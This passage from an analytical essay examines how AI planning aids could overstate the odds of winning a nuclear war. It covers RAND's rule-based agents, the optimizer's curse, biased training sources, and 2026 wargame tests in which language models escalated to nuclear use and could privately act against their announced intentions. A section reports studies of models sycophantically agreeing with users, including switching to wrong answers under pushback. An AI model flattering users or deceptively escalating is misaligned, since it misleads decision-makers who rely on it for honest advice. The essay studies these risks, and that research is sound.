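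*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) gives the fullest description of how the agents made decisions. Experts disagreed about how Soviet and American leaders would behave, so the Center built several models of each, called "Ivans" and "Sams". An analyst began by writing a short essay on one leader's world view, values and temperament, then filled in a checklist that included the leader's willingness to use nuclear weapons and opinion of the opponent. The analyst next ranked the escalations in the order they should be programmed and turned the profile into many if-then rules. One rule told an Ivan to treat NATO mobilisation as a warning of conventional war in Europe.

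During a game, the agent first assessed the situation and adjusted its assumptions about the opponent and how combat worked. It projected what would happen next, summarising many details as status, prospects and risks. It then set limits on escalation that fitted the leader's strategy, and chose objectives and a war plan. Before carrying out the plan, it could run a "look-ahead", a simulation based on its own assumptions, and reconsider if the result was bad.

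Suppose an Ivan has invaded West Germany and his advance has stalled. His rules rate his prospects as poor and allow him to use a few nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. If he assumes that Sam is timid, the look-ahead shows Sam giving way and the war passes the stopping test. If he assumes that Sam will retaliate, the look-ahead shows the same plan ending in disaster, so he looks for another. The decision to use nuclear weapons therefore depends on a belief about the enemy that an analyst wrote into the program before the game began. The Center's builders allowed for mistaken beliefs so they could study how leaders misjudge each other. In 1986 they still planned to add a second look-ahead with worst-case assumptions about the opponent.

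Davis and colleagues did not claim to predict what real leaders would do. Programs of this type usually copied the knowledge of proven experts, but the team pointed out that nobody was an expert on wars between superpowers, since there had never been one. They called their framework reasonably natural and logical, but "by no means uniquely correct" as a simulation of real decision-makers. Nobody had yet scrutinized the prototypes thoroughly. The main check so far had been seminar war games, some of whose players had long experience of gaming or government. The games convinced the team that the agents captured the issues these experienced players thought important, a conclusion they called "unabashedly subjective".

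The builders were also modest about how the agents should be used. They intended the agents to test military strategies, replace a missing team in a war game, and help people study deterrence and how wars end, but did not list advising a president in a crisis. They also valued writing the rules because it forced people to say exactly when they thought a leader would use nuclear weapons. Two analysts could then find where they disagreed without having to agree on a single forecast.

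### Rules that people could read

RAND's developers called their work artificial intelligence and wrote the rules in a programming language close to English. Analysts with modest programming skills could read and change the important rules, and the agents produced basic explanations of their decisions. Levin and Builder had wanted the reasons for each move to be explicit, reproducible and open to debate.

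People can rarely find a rule behind the advice of learned models, including the language models that researchers have since put into war games. A language model contains billions of numbers set during training, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "NATO mobilisation means conventional war". The model can write an explanation of its advice, but that explanation may not match how it produced the advice. The model may also give different answers to the same question.

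Readable rules have limits, however. A KGB analyst could presumably look up any of the program's 40,000 elements, but nobody could keep them all in mind, and looking at the weights would not have revealed that the premise was doubtful. Two teams examined Tsygichko's model for six months and confirmed its findings, but the General Staff still suppressed them. Hand-written rules also cover only the situations their writers have thought of, whereas a language model will respond to almost any situation someone can describe. In 1986, RAND still needed to extend its rules to wars centred on the Middle East or the Far East.

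Readable rules make mistakes easier to correct. An analyst who thought one of RAND's Ivans was too quick to use nuclear weapons could find the rule responsible, change it and play the same war again. With a language model, the analyst would have to test it on many crises to work out what made it recommend nuclear use. Retraining might correct that behaviour, but it could also change the model's advice in crises that nobody had tested.

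## How could AI overstate the chance of winning even without biased inputs?

An AI system could overstate the chance of winning a nuclear war even if it had an accurate count of the enemy's warheads, honest test results for its own side's missiles and a complete account of fire, fallout and famine. The error could come from how it learns from the past, chooses among plans, represents the enemy or combines its estimates. Nuclear scholars have made some of these arguments for decades. Others come from statistics and machine learning, and applying them to nuclear planning takes some inference because the planning systems are secret.

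### No nuclear wars to learn from

Developers improve a learned model by comparing its predictions with what happened. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that there are no training data for fighting nuclear wars, and that data from other wars are a poor substitute because no two wars are the same. In 1986, RAND's team acknowledged the same problem with its Red and Blue agents.

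A model would have to estimate the chance of winning from missile tests, exercises, simulations and past crises. A lack of data doesn't in itself make an estimate too high, but these sources tend to. In every past crisis between nuclear-armed states, the opponent stopped short of nuclear war, whatever risks a government took. A model trained on those crises might predict that an enemy hit by two nuclear warheads would also stop, although none of the crises involved a nuclear strike. Exercises can also make the estimate too high, because the organisers usually want the war to go on long enough for everyone to practise.

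Nobody could properly check an AI's predicted chance of winning a nuclear war. A system is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Checking this takes many outcomes, especially for probabilities close to certainty. In the first section's example, the government should concede if its chance of success was 95 per cent and attack if it was 99.5 per cent. If the true chance was 95 per cent, a run of 59 victories would still occur about one time in 20, so ordinary statistical evidence for the higher figure would require roughly 59 nuclear wars, all of them won.

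### How good are AI forecasts?

AI systems have become very good forecasters on subjects with many known outcomes. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The comparison is less certain because it relied on human forecasts collected in 2024. Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant, compared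 with about 20 points a year earlier.

Part of this progress came from feedback. According to the Hindustan Times, developers can wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of old data and run it again on a past question with different instructions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that such tests are prone to error because information about the answers can leak in. A developer who wanted to test a bot this way on nuclear crises would have few to use, and if the bot's language model was trained on history books, its training data would already include how those crises ended.

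Calibration also varies greatly with the kind of question. Two papers studied tasks with many observed outcomes. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven model versions on football matches and found no consistent bias in their probabilities. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated success rates on cybersecurity tests, and their estimates for the largest test were off by an average of only 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

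Results were worse for events without close precedents. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) measured the average gap between models' confidence and their accuracy. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was only two or three points on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. But all the models were overconfident, by 16 to 31 points, when judging whether a future scientific advance was feasible. A model's good record on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three older models, including GPT-4o, on 568 questions about world events. Events the models rated at about 50 per cent typically happened less often than that.

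In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 unsuitable problems. For the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 62 per cent, but it solved only nine, or 10 per cent. Its estimates would have scored better if it had answered "50 per cent" every time. It was often overconfident because it mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof.

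The model's probabilities were still useful for ranking. Khaitan and colleagues found that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time. A planning system with the same pattern of errors could rank attack options sensibly and still be badly wrong about whether the best one would work. Mathematics is very different from war, though, and nine successes are a small sample. The model also chose the problems itself and kept only those it gave good odds, which favours problems whose odds it had overestimated.

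### The optimizer's curse

Planning software can overstate the chance of winning when it compares many plans and recommends the one with the highest estimate. That plan tends to turn out worse than estimated, because a plan is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this error in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose State A's staff evaluates 10 plans for attacking State B, and each would truly succeed half the time, by whichever test of winning A has chosen. The staff's estimates are unbiased, but they have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The staff sends the government the plan with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the relevant result: the highest of 10 such estimates is too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations.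 The best plan therefore looks as if it would succeed 65 per cent of the time. The same calculation for larger numbers of plans gives:

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best plan | True chance of success | Chance that some plan looks better than 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 74% |

The proof is short. Let the chosen plan have estimate *V* and true value *T*, and let the plan that is truly best have estimate *V*′ and true value *T*′. The chosen plan has the highest estimate, so *V* is at least *V*′. The best plan has the highest true value, so *T* is at most *T*′. It follows that

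*V* − *T* ≥ *V*′ − *T*′.

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side, the overstatement of the chosen plan, therefore averages at least zero, and in practice its average is almost always positive.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the optimizer can be choosing well even though its estimate of what the choice will achieve is too optimistic. In the example, all the plans are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one A picks. The harm comes when A's government compares the chosen plan with not fighting. If it would attack only when the chance of success was above 80 per cent, a search through 10 plans would mislead it about once in 75 times, and a search through 1,000 about three times in four. A faster computer, by searching more plans, could therefore change the advice from peace to war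 without any new information about the enemy.

The example is close to a worst case, because the plans are equally good and the errors are independent. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) simulation of three options, if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations, and the best-looking option is truly the best 73 per cent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the overstatement almost disappears. These figures correct a mistake in the original simulation, which had put the overstatement at 0.22 instead of 0.54.

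War plans also share some of their errors because most depend on the same missiles. If half the variance of each error were common to all 1,000 plans, the best-looking plan would appear to have a 0.73 chance of winning instead of 0.82. But a shared error can make every plan fail at once.

The curse is worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, cited in a comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, found that selection can then favour the wrong option. Suppose one well-understood plan truly has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the staff estimates it almost exactly. The staff also considers 100 plans that rely on untried methods, such as a cyberattack on B's command network. Each truly has a 50 per cent chance, but the estimates have errors of 0.1, as before. The highest of these estimates will average about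 75 per cent, so the search will usually recommend an untried plan over the better one.

AI forecasting itself illustrates the need to allow for selection. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, so some were bound to look good by luck. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated that, after accounting for the number of tests, none of the forecasters had beaten the market prices they were given.

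### Correcting the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and pull it towards a prior, which is what the staff would have expected before the analysis. In the simplest version,

adjusted estimate = *m* + *w*(*V* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

Here *V* is the original estimate, *m* is the average true chance of success for plans of this kind, *s* is the standard deviation of those true chances, and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example of 1,000 plans, the true chances are identical, so *s* and *w* are both zero, and the formula lowers the estimate from 0.82 to 0.5, the correct answer. If *s* were 0.1, as large as *e*, *w* would be one half and the adjusted estimate would be 0.66.

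The formula's inputs are hard to choose. Ben-Haim asks of the probability distributions it needs, "where do you get these pdf's?" A drug company can look at how earlier drugs turned out, but military planners have no record of earlier nuclear wars. Strategists would also disagree about *m*. Jervis would presumably have set it close to zero, and Gray much higher.

A staff could try to learn the prior from the plans themselves, as in the hierarchical Bayesian methods that Gelman recommends. A's 1,000 estimates average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the staff believes that its errors alone account for that spread, it will conclude that the plans hardly differ and reduce 0.82 to about 0.5. If it believes that its errors have a standard deviation of only 0.05, it will conclude that most of the spread is real. In that case *w* is 0.75, and the adjusted estimate is 0.74. Only a record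 of outcomes could show which belief was right. If some mistake had raised all 1,000 estimates by the same amount, this method would not correct it.

Smith and Winkler wrote about decisions such as how to develop an oil field, so applying their argument to war plans is an extension. The mathematics still applies, but the size of the effect depends on how large the errors in nuclear estimates are, which nobody has been able to measure. The curse would have little effect on a staff that compared five very different options by hand, but it becomes a serious problem when software can produce and score thousands of similar plans.

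### A plan tuned to a fixed enemy

A system that forecasts a war needs a model of the enemy, and a search for the best plan will select whichever one does best against that model. Suppose State B hides its last missile trucks in either a northern or a southern forest, and State A has only enough warheads left to destroy one forest. In past exercises, B used the northern forest 70 per cent of the time. Based on this record, A's best plan is to attack the north, with an apparent 70 per cent chance of success.

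But if B suspects that A has studied its exercises, it can move the trucks south, and A's plan will certainly fail. B might even have used the north in those exercises to mislead A. If A instead chose a forest by tossing a coin, it would succeed half the time wherever B put the trucks. The 70 per cent figure is accurate for the past exercises but unreliable as a forecast, so the plan the search found looks better than a coin toss but can do much worse.

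A more detailed model gives a search more weaknesses to exploit. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that B's leaders will wait for a second radar to confirm an attack before launching their missiles. A search through thousands of possible timings might find that if A destroys the second radar first, the simulated leaders keep waiting until their missiles are destroyed. A's disarming strike succeeds in the simulation because nobody wrote a rule for a radar that suddenly goes silent. Real leaders could well treat the silence as confirmation of an attack and launch.

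Nuclear scholars have made parts of this argument. Wirtz objected to the assumption of peacetime readiness in Lieber and Press's model, though he wasn't discussing AI. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that AI tools can learn in counterintuitive ways their designers did not intend, and that systems built on hand-written rules often do badly in novel situations. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argued more generally that if AI becomes good at solving a military problem, a savvy adversary "will attempt to change the problem". The more specific claim, that an automated search would exploit gaps in a model of a nuclear enemy, is an inference from machine learning.

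The enemy may also have AI advisers. AI Frontiers argues that no state will reveal what its military AI can really do, so opposing systems will probably meet for the first time in a live conflict. A model trained on the enemy's old exercises would reflect how the enemy behaved before it had AI advice.

Developers can reduce the problem by letting the simulated enemy search for its best reply. In the example of the forests, a program that did this would find the move to the south and give A a 50 per cent chance of success, not 70. But for the program to find B's best reply, developers have to specify what B's leaders want. They can easily assume that the leaders want to keep their missiles, but will find it much harder to say whether the leaders would rather surrender or fire the missiles they have left.

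### Physics and guesswork in one score

Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish prediction (filling in missing information from the available data) from judgement (deciding what the possible outcomes are worth). In the first section's formula, the probability of success *p* is a prediction, and the values of success, disaster and conceding are judgements. A has to predict B's response to an attack, but that response depends on the judgement of B's leaders, who may not know what they would do until they are attacked.

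A single score can hide all of these differences. Suppose A's staff estimates a 95 per cent chance that a limited strike will destroy its targets, using data from many missile tests, and a 60 per cent chance that B will then stop fighting, because one expert on B's president thinks so. The program multiplies the two and reports a 57 per cent chance of passing the stopping test. If a second expert put the chance of B stopping at 30 per cent, the result would be 29 per cent, and if a third said 90 per cent, it would be 86. Even perfect missiles would raise the original 57 per cent only to 60, so better physical estimates would not make the forecast much more reliable.

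This loses information, and the optimizer's curse can turn that loss into optimism. Suppose A's software scores 1,000 such plans, with small errors in the physical estimates and large ones in the guesses about B. The highest-scoring plan will usually be one with an unusually favourable guess about B. A's government may read the score as a measure of how well the attack would work, when it mostly reflects how cooperative B is assumed to be.

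The software may also combine predictions with value judgements. If a programmer valued disaster at −100 instead of the −1,000 used in the first section, the chance of success needed to favour war would fall from 99 per cent to 90. The software would then recommend a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success that it would otherwise have rejected, even though no prediction had changed. If it displayed only "attack preferred", users could not tell that the recommendation depended on the value given to disaster.

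Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgements are. They expect machines to do best at logistics, where data is plentiful and goals are clear, and people to do best at strategy and command, where data is sparse and judgements are difficult. They place intelligence and planning in between, and think people and machines should share this work, because they assume it has plenty of data. There is plenty of data on missile reliability, but not on an enemy's willingness to surrender after a nuclear attack, so nuclear planning belongs partly with strategy and command.

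*Prediction and Judgment* (2021), which is about war in general, concluded that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. Sienkiewicz had raised a related concern about leaders' behaviour long before. None of these writers claimed that people are good at guessing an enemy's intentions. A human planner who multiplied the same two figures would also get 57 per cent, but software can do this for thousands of plans, and the guess becomes harder to spot each time.

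### Searching for ways to fail

Analysts can also use the same computing power to find weak plans. Leo Keay, who uses language models to simulate nuclear crises, argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, that the purpose should be to explore possible outcomes, not to predict them. He argues that analysts who can examine millions of scenarios instead of a handful would see their own assumptions more clearly and could find where a stable situation might break down. In his view, refusing to use such tools would mean relying on narrower evidence in a field where mistakes are catastrophic. In his simulations, decisive victories were rare, and the most common outcomes included stalemates and bargaining amid severe damage.

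Keay is right that a wide search need not make war look more winnable, but the effect depends on what the staff searches for. The optimizer's curse applies in full if the software tries 1,000 plans under one set of assumptions and keeps the best. Testing one plan under 1,000 sets of assumptions and reporting the failures makes that plan look weaker instead. In the forest example, this second kind of search would quickly find that A's attack fails if the trucks go south. A staff could use the first kind to find a promising plan and then the second to find out how it could fail.

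A search for failures still covers only the possibilities that the simulation can represent. RUSI also reports that Keay's exercises with human players produced the same result as the models: a state would be most likely to use nuclear weapons when it faced defeat in a regional war, rather than national collapse. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Keay had given the models insights from wargames. Running a simulation hundreds of times shows how its results vary but adds no facts about how leaders behave in a nuclear war.

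Ben-Haim's method favours robust plans without requiring a prior. The staff sets a minimum acceptable result, then picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error, relative to its typical error, and still meet that minimum. Suppose A requires at least a 60 per cent chance of success. One plan has an estimated chance of 82 per cent with a typical error of 10 percentage points, so it can tolerate an error 2.2 times the typical size. Another has an estimated chance of 75 per cent with a typical error of 3 points, so it can tolerate an error five times the typical size. The staff would choose the second plan under this method, although an ordinary search would have recommended the first. But the staff still has to know how large its typical errors are, and it has no past cases to show how wrong it might be about what B's leaders would do after a nuclear attack.

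## How could AI repeat the biases of existing strategy?

Searching through thousands of plans can overstate the chance of winning even if nobody involved is biased. Strategists have also held mistaken beliefs about war for decades at a time. An AI system could absorb those beliefs from the strategists' writing, simulators and goals, or from the person asking the question. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that AI models built on human input often magnify human biases. It cites sexist content as a precedent but gives no example from nuclear planning. The best-studied bias shared by several military staffs dates from before 1914.

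### The cult of the offensive

In the decades before the First World War, many European officers believed that the attacker had the advantage. Van Evera (1984) argued in *The Cult of the Offensive* that this belief was a principal cause of the war. He thought machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown. Yet Alfred von Schlieffen, who wrote Germany's war plan, said that attack was the best defence, and a British general wrote that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens".

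Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, thought he could prove mathematically that better guns favoured the attacker. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000. If every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch's sums were right, but he left out that attackers cross open ground while defenders lie in trenches. Suppose one in 100 of the defenders' bullets hits an attacker, and one in 1,000 of the attackers' bullets hits a defender. In a ten-minute advance, the attackers would lose about 100 men at the slower rate of fire and more than 900 at the faster one.

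German leaders also expected other countries to give way. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Germany's growing strength might bring Britain to a peaceful settlement. On 3 August 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, still expected to reach an understanding with Belgium once its government saw how serious the situation was. Belgium fought, and Britain entered the war. A planner who expects a nuclear-armed enemy to stop fighting after a limited strike makes the same kind of guess.

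In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, the political scientist Jack Snyder (1984) argued that the armies favoured attack because it suited them as organisations. An attacker can plan its moves in advance, while a defender has to improvise. Attacking also left less room for diplomats and politicians, and the promise of short, cheap wars raised the army's standing with the public. In France, politicians wanted shorter military service, and both sides of that debate agreed that short-service conscripts were fit only for defence. Officers who wanted longer service therefore had a reason to insist on attacking. In Russia, one group of generals wanted to attack Germany and another Austria-Hungary. No civilian had the power to choose between them, so the army planned both offensives with too few troops for either.

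Critics dispute much of this account. Keir Lieber, who also wrote about American nuclear primacy, used newer evidence in *The New History of World War I* (2007) to argue that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and provoked it anyway to dominate Europe. For example, Germany decided not to invade the Netherlands because it would need a neutral neighbour to trade through in a long war. Lieber also found that some of the officers who best understood how costly the war might be were among the most active in calling for it. Snyder and Lieber (2008) continued the dispute in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*.

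If Lieber is right, Germany's leaders predicted the losses from the war fairly well and decided that dominating Europe was worth it, so better forecasts would not have stopped them.

Other critics think the armies were more reasonable than the word "cult" suggests. *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) finds that armies had a compelling military reason to stress the offensive spirit, because soldiers needed the will to advance as well as modern weapons. A writer in War on the Rocks points out that European armies did not ignore the evidence, since they drew their doctrine from three fairly recent wars. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914* uses the papers of the French general Castelnau to argue that blaming France's early defeats on its offensive doctrine is much too simple. In *1914 Revisited*, Sagan (1986) agrees that all sides saw great advantages in striking first, but he puts more weight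 on alliances. For example, Russia had reason to attack Germany early so that France would not be defeated alone.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that a shared delusion caused the war. They are less effective against the narrower claim that matters for AI, which is that officers sometimes produced arguments and studies that supported what their organisations already wanted. Foch's arithmetic misled his readers regardless of what the German leaders expected.

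### Learning from strategic writing

A language model learns from its training text which statements tend to follow which. If many authors repeat a mistaken belief, the model may repeat it too. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, argues that professional militaries exaggerate how hostile other states are, how easy conquest is, how much a country gains by moving first, and how readily other states give in to a powerful one, and that they understate the costs of war. In his view, officers spread these ideas to win money and independence for their services, not to start wars, but they can come to believe what they say. A model could learn these ideas from text that gives no sign of why officers spread them.

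Some of Van Evera's American examples concern nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the Air Force favoured counterforce, which required a large nuclear arsenal, while the Army and Navy accepted a much smaller deterrent. Late in that decade, Air Force intelligence also gave a higher estimate of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles, than Army and Navy intelligence did. A model trained mainly on one service's papers would probably lean towards that service's estimate.

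Final documents can also omit their writers' earlier doubts. According to Snyder, Schlieffen and Moltke saw serious problems with the German war plan, including a shortage of troops, difficult supply lines and the danger that Russia would attack before Paris fell. Early versions of the plan recorded such fears, but later ones dropped them without resolving them. A model given only the last version would have no information about them, just as a model trained on damage tables that cover only blast would have no information about fire.

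A model may also misidentify a document's purpose. In 1999 the historian Terence Zuber argued that Schlieffen's 1905 plan was never a real war plan. On his account, Schlieffen wrote it to persuade the government to pay for a bigger army, which would explain why it used units that did not exist. Other historians think Zuber goes too far. But if he is even partly right, a model that treated the document as a real war plan would overestimate what the German army of 1905 could do.

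### Learning from a simulator

Developers can also train an AI system on simulated wars, because there are no real nuclear wars to learn from. The system then learns the assumptions of whoever built the simulator. Snyder reports that the German general staff rigged a 1912 war game in which Germany sent its main force against Russia instead of France. The staff added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French attack and left unrealistically few German defenders in Alsace-Lorraine, and the French overran them before Germany could win in the east. The result seemed to confirm that Germany had to attack France first, although games held around the turn of the century had found that even a small German force could hold off the French.

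A system trained on the 1912 game would have learned that defending in the west fails, while one trained on the earlier games would have learned the opposite. Soviet planners could have had the same problem in the 1970s. Tsygichko's models predicted that an army could not keep fighting after a nuclear exchange, but General Gareev's calculations predicted that it could.

Running the simulator more often does not correct its assumptions. Suppose a programmer guesses that an enemy would stop fighting after a limited nuclear strike 60 per cent of the time, and writes that into the simulator. After a million simulated wars, a learning system would typically estimate the figure to within a tenth of a percentage point of 60. That estimate would only reproduce the programmer's guess and would provide no evidence about the real enemy. The guess would also be harder to find in the trained system than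 in the simulator's written rules.

### Rewarding what is easy to count

An AI system that searches for a good plan needs a score to maximise. The number of targets destroyed is an obvious choice because planners already calculate it. Suppose State A compares two attacks on State B, which has 200 warheads. The first attack destroys 190 warheads. The second destroys 170 warheads and 60 empty hangars. If each warhead and each hangar counts as one target, the system will prefer the second attack, by 230 targets to 190. But the second attack leaves B with 30 warheads instead of 10. If A's defences stop half of the remaining warheads and each of the others kills 800,000 people, A loses 12 million people instead of four million.

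The choice of measure has also shaped public argument about nuclear forces. In *Analysis or Propaganda?*, Salman, Sullivan and Van Evera (1989) examined how people measured American nuclear strength between 1969 and 1988, and criticised public assessments for using measures that showed little about whether the forces could carry out their missions.

The number of warheads a country has can differ greatly from the number that would survive an attack. Suppose country C has 3,000 warheads on 300 missiles, all in silos, and country D has 1,000 warheads, all on submarines at sea. By a simple count, C is three times as strong. If C attacks first, D still has its 1,000 warheads. If D attacks first with two warheads per silo, and each silo has the 2.4 per cent chance of survival calculated earlier, C keeps about seven missiles carrying 70 warheads. Officials in D could quote the total count to argue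 for a bigger budget, or the number of surviving warheads to reassure the public.

An AI system given the count as its measure would wrongly rate C as winning, and better software would only produce the same error faster. People who know the subject may notice that a count is misleading and ignore it, but nothing in a system built to maximise a score would make it do so.

### Agreeing with the user

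Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with the user. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust models to give answers that people rate highly, and people like agreement. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to agree in 58 per cent of cases. Often this corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15 per cent of cases a model ended up with a wrong one, and objections that cited a source were the most likely to cause this. That is worrying for military staffs, whose members routinely cite documents to support their views.

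*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In its experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers more highly. Neither study tested military advice, and newer models may behave differently.

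A sycophantic adviser's approval is weak evidence that a plan is sound. Suppose a president thinks a plan has an even chance of being sound. A good adviser approves 90 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of unsound ones, so its approval should raise the president's estimate to 75 per cent. A sycophantic adviser approves 95 per cent of sound plans and 85 per cent of unsound ones, so its approval should raise the estimate only to 53 per cent. A president who mistakes the sycophantic adviser for the good one will therefore overestimate the plan's chance of being sound by 22 percentage points.

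*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* describes a problem older than AI, in which autocrats choose advisers for loyalty and so rarely hear that they are wrong. It also cites experimental war games in which overconfident players were more likely to attack, because they expected to win. A sycophantic model could create the same problem for an elected leader by failing to challenge their mistakes.

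A sycophantic model would reinforce an official's doubts about a plan as well as support for it, so sycophancy does not inherently favour war. The danger is greatest when everyone who consults the model hopes for the same answer. Even the wording of a request can convey that hope. For example, asking "Which of these attacks would disarm B?" implies that one of them would.

### Does strategic writing favour escalation?

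Strategic writing contains many warnings about nuclear war, so a model trained on it will not necessarily recommend escalation, even though scholars write a great deal about how conflicts grow and wars leave more records than quiet settlements do. The warnings include Jervis's case against nuclear victory and many repetitions of the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Preble and Ruiz argue that a state needs only a force that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return, and that anything beyond this signals offensive intent. They add that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed the United States could dominate every stage of it. Modern readers also learn about the cult of the offensive largely from authors who criticise it.

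Military authors also differ in their biases. Van Evera found no clear evidence that officers innately prefer war, and he judged that the American military had been no more hawkish than American civilians since 1945. He also thought that militaries tend to be pessimistic in peacetime about how a future war would go, and too optimistic once they are fighting one. If so, a model trained on peacetime assessments might underestimate the chance of victory, and one trained on wartime reports might overestimate it.

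Snyder wrote in 1984 that Soviet civilian leaders repeatedly denied that anyone could win a nuclear war, while the military under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov claimed that the Soviet Union could win one with acceptable losses. Snyder suspected that the dispute was really about military spending. A model trained on Soviet writing from those years could produce arguments for either position, depending on which side's papers were in its training data.

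A model's answer may depend less on the overall balance of its training text than on the passages that most resemble the question. Suppose 95 of every 100 passages about nuclear war argue that nobody can win one, and the other five come from war plans. A planner who writes a request in the style of a war plan may get an answer that resembles those five. Developers can shift the balance further by giving a model extra training on military documents. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says there is at best nascent evidence about how militaries will build AI into their nuclear systems, so outsiders cannot know which documents they would use.

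Testers should therefore measure the direction of the bias, which may differ between models, since experiments have found that advice varies with the countries named and the framing of the question. A tester could give a model 100 fictional wars in which arithmetic settles whether the attacker passes the disarming test, with 50 successes and 50 failures. A model that reported 60 successes would be too optimistic overall. But a model that reported 50 could have mistaken 20 failures for successes and 20 successes for failures, so the tester should count the two kinds of error separately. To help separate a bias about countries from sycophancy, the tester could repeat the test with the countries swapped, and then with a user who hopes for victory and one who doubts it.

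## What have tests of language models in nuclear crises found?

Several groups of researchers have put language models into simulated nuclear crises. They have mostly recorded what the models chose to do, which is easier to measure than whether a model correctly judged that a war could be won. In the most widely reported test, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). He is not the Keith Payne who wrote with Colin Gray.

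### Payne's tournament

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One side had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time. Payne numbered the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but showed the models only the descriptions. On this scale, nuclear signals started at 125 and nuclear strikes started at 450, with a strike on a single military target.

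The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the scale. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

### What the 95 per cent counts

Press reports said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies that figure to signalling, but Payne says in the release that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games.

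Payne reports that both sides sent nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and that at least one side reached 450 or above in 20 of the 21. Reaching 450 or above counts as using nuclear weapons, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy the enemy's cities, so a model that jumped straight to 850 would be counted even if no weapon had exploded. Payne writes that models made such threats before any nuclear use three times. If those were three separate games in which nobody went on to use a weapon, the share with nuclear use would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 per cent.

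Payne's counts also include accidents. The press therefore repeated a figure that Payne had given, but the share of games with deliberate nuclear use could well be lower. His results for each model, as a share of its 14 games, were:

| Model | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
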